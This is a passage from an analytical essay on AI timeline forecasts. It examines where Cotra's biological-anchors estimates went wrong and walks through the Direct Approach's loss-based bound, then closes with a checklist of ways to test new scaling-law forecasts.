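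The exponent of 0.8 is the ratio α/b, where α is the exponent for model size and b is the exponent of the learning curve. In the joint formula for model size and data, the best way to divide computation makes n grow as N^(α/b). According to *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra relied heavily on the 2020 results of Kaplan and colleagues for the value of 0.8, and the Chinchilla experiments later showed that it should be about 1.

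That curve was wrong, but the error had a fairly small effect on the forecast. In the discussion of a post by nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton calculates that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the day would need ten times more computation than Cotra had estimated, which would delay her date by a few years. nostalgebraist points out the oddity that the Chinchilla result reduced the computation needed to train good models, yet makes Cotra's date later, because she fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain. Her range for the exponent also included 1.

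The larger error was underestimating how quickly methods would improve. Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra's expectations for spending and chip prices were about right, but that she assumed methods would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by 200%. With some smaller errors in the same direction, her forecast was that available computation, adjusted for better methods, would grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is growth of about 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold.

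Cotra based her figure mainly on one study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at such a broad goal. Later research found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is higher for hard ones, where more improvements remain. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

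A related model by Tom Davidson gave a median forecast of 2043, which moved to 2030 when John Crox used Epoch AI's growth figures. This supports the explanation that methods improved faster than the earlier curve assumed, but *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation the forecasted AI would need, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong.

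The objection has some force. If methods improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2026, a training run of 10^26 operations, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 took, would be worth about 7 × 10^28 operations with 2020 methods. That is less than a hundredth of the lowest median that Cotra got from the scaling law. In Epoch AI's summary, only one of her six guesses has a median below 7 × 10^28. That guess, with a median of about 10^28, is based on the operations a human brain performs from birth to age 32, and she gave it 5% of the weight. If transformative AI arrives soon with training runs near today's scale, she will have overestimated the computation required as well as underestimated the pace of progress.

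The horizon length H is a likely source of such an error. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that power laws with similar exponents also appear in reinforcement learning, but the multiplier can vary a lot between environments. So a multiplier measured on one task may not hold for another.

AI with the impact Cotra described has not arrived, so her forecast cannot be judged yet, but she and others now expect it sooner. In her 2022 update, Cotra gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, partly because training on short tasks might be enough. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she writes that software forecasts she had made on January 14 already felt much too conservative a month later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for an "automated coder" from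 late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software work, a lower bar than Cotra's.

### Text that passes for human

The fourth forecast starts from the loss. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) call their method the Direct Approach. They assume that if a model's writing is indistinguishable from an expert's over a long enough passage, the model is at least as competent as the expert. They then use a scaling law to calculate the computation needed to reach that point.

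The link is a property of cross-entropy loss. It equals the entropy of the text plus a term that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If the floor c is the entropy, that term is the reducible loss, R. It determines how fast a judge can identify the writer:

1. An ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities, starts with even odds. On human text, each token shifts the logarithm of the odds toward the right answer by R on average.
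2. The judge stops at 90% confidence, when the odds are 9 to 1 and their logarithm is 2.2. One verdict in ten is wrong, so the average shift toward the right answer is 0.8 × 2.2, or about 1.8.
3. The ideal judge therefore needs about 1.8/R tokens. A human judge makes less use of the evidence and needs s times as many.

The passage length at which a human can identify the model is then

k ≈ 1.8·s/R

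Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 under the original formula. An ideal judge would need about seven tokens to identify the model's text, and a human who needs 50 times as many (s = 50) would need about 350, or a few paragraphs.

Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from Epoch AI's staff for the two unknowns. They put s mostly between 10 and 290, and the length required for transformative work mostly between 3,000 and 142,000 tokens. The middle values, about 53 and 21,000, require R to fall to about 0.0045. Under the original Chinchilla law, with a data exponent of 0.28, reaching that value takes about 10^35 operations. A passage ten times longer would take three million times as many operations.

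These figures depend heavily on the fitted curve. With the constants from the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla law, meeting the same requirement takes about 3 × 10^32 operations, roughly 1/400 as many. The two curves differ little over the range of the original experiments, but the Direct Approach extrapolates them to a reducible loss about a fiftieth of Chinchilla's.

The method also treats the fitted floor as the entropy of the text. If part of the floor comes from the model's limits, a judge could still tell the model's writing from a human's after unlimited training.

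Barnett and Besiroglu call their result a soft upper bound. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* gives 10^40 operations as a reasonable hard upper bound, with a central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35 using 2022 methods. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* adds trends in spending, prices and methods, and concludes that AI will probably have dramatic effects on science and the economy "within several decades" if the trends continue. It cautions that this is not its authors' overall view.

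No known training run comes near these amounts, so the bound remains untested. An early arrival of transformative AI would not contradict it, because a model can be useful long before its writing passes for human. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* states that a model can be superhuman and still easy to tell from a person. In the comparison of OpenAI's models in 2026, reinforcement learning raised capability scores by 22 points at almost the same pretraining loss. Someone who reads the upper bound as an expected date could therefore be decades late, even if their loss forecast is exactly right.

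This interpretation of the loss can at least be tested. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and rewarding them for deciding quickly and accurately whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing their speed with that of an ideal judge would give s. Finding the right passage length is harder. They suggest starting with games such as chess, where researchers can compare the computation the method predicts with the amount it took to reach human performance.

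### A checklist for new forecasts

- Compare the target with the likely floor. Hestness and colleagues' language targets were close to the entropy of English, where a curve without a floor is least reliable.
- Recalculate the main result from the stated exponent. This takes a minute, and it shows that the speech forecast should have been 20 times the data instead of 33, and that the $100 billion ImageNet estimate needs the fourteenth power instead of the ninth.
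- Check what varies from one point on the curve to the next. Thompson and colleagues compared different models on one data set, which cannot show what more data would bring.
- Work out how many years of better methods would close the gap. By Thompson and colleagues' own estimate, 15 years would have been enough for a factor of 10^5.
- Find the inputs that compound every year, and vary those first. Cotra's growth rate for methods mattered far more than her exponent of 0.8, although she had studied it least.
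- Repeat the calculation with another published fit. For the Direct Approach, the refitted Chinchilla law changes the answer by a factor of about 400.
- Ask whether the result is a bound or a best guess, and what evidence connects the loss to the task. The Direct Approach gives an upper bound, and its link from loss to competence relies on two quantities that its authors had to guess.
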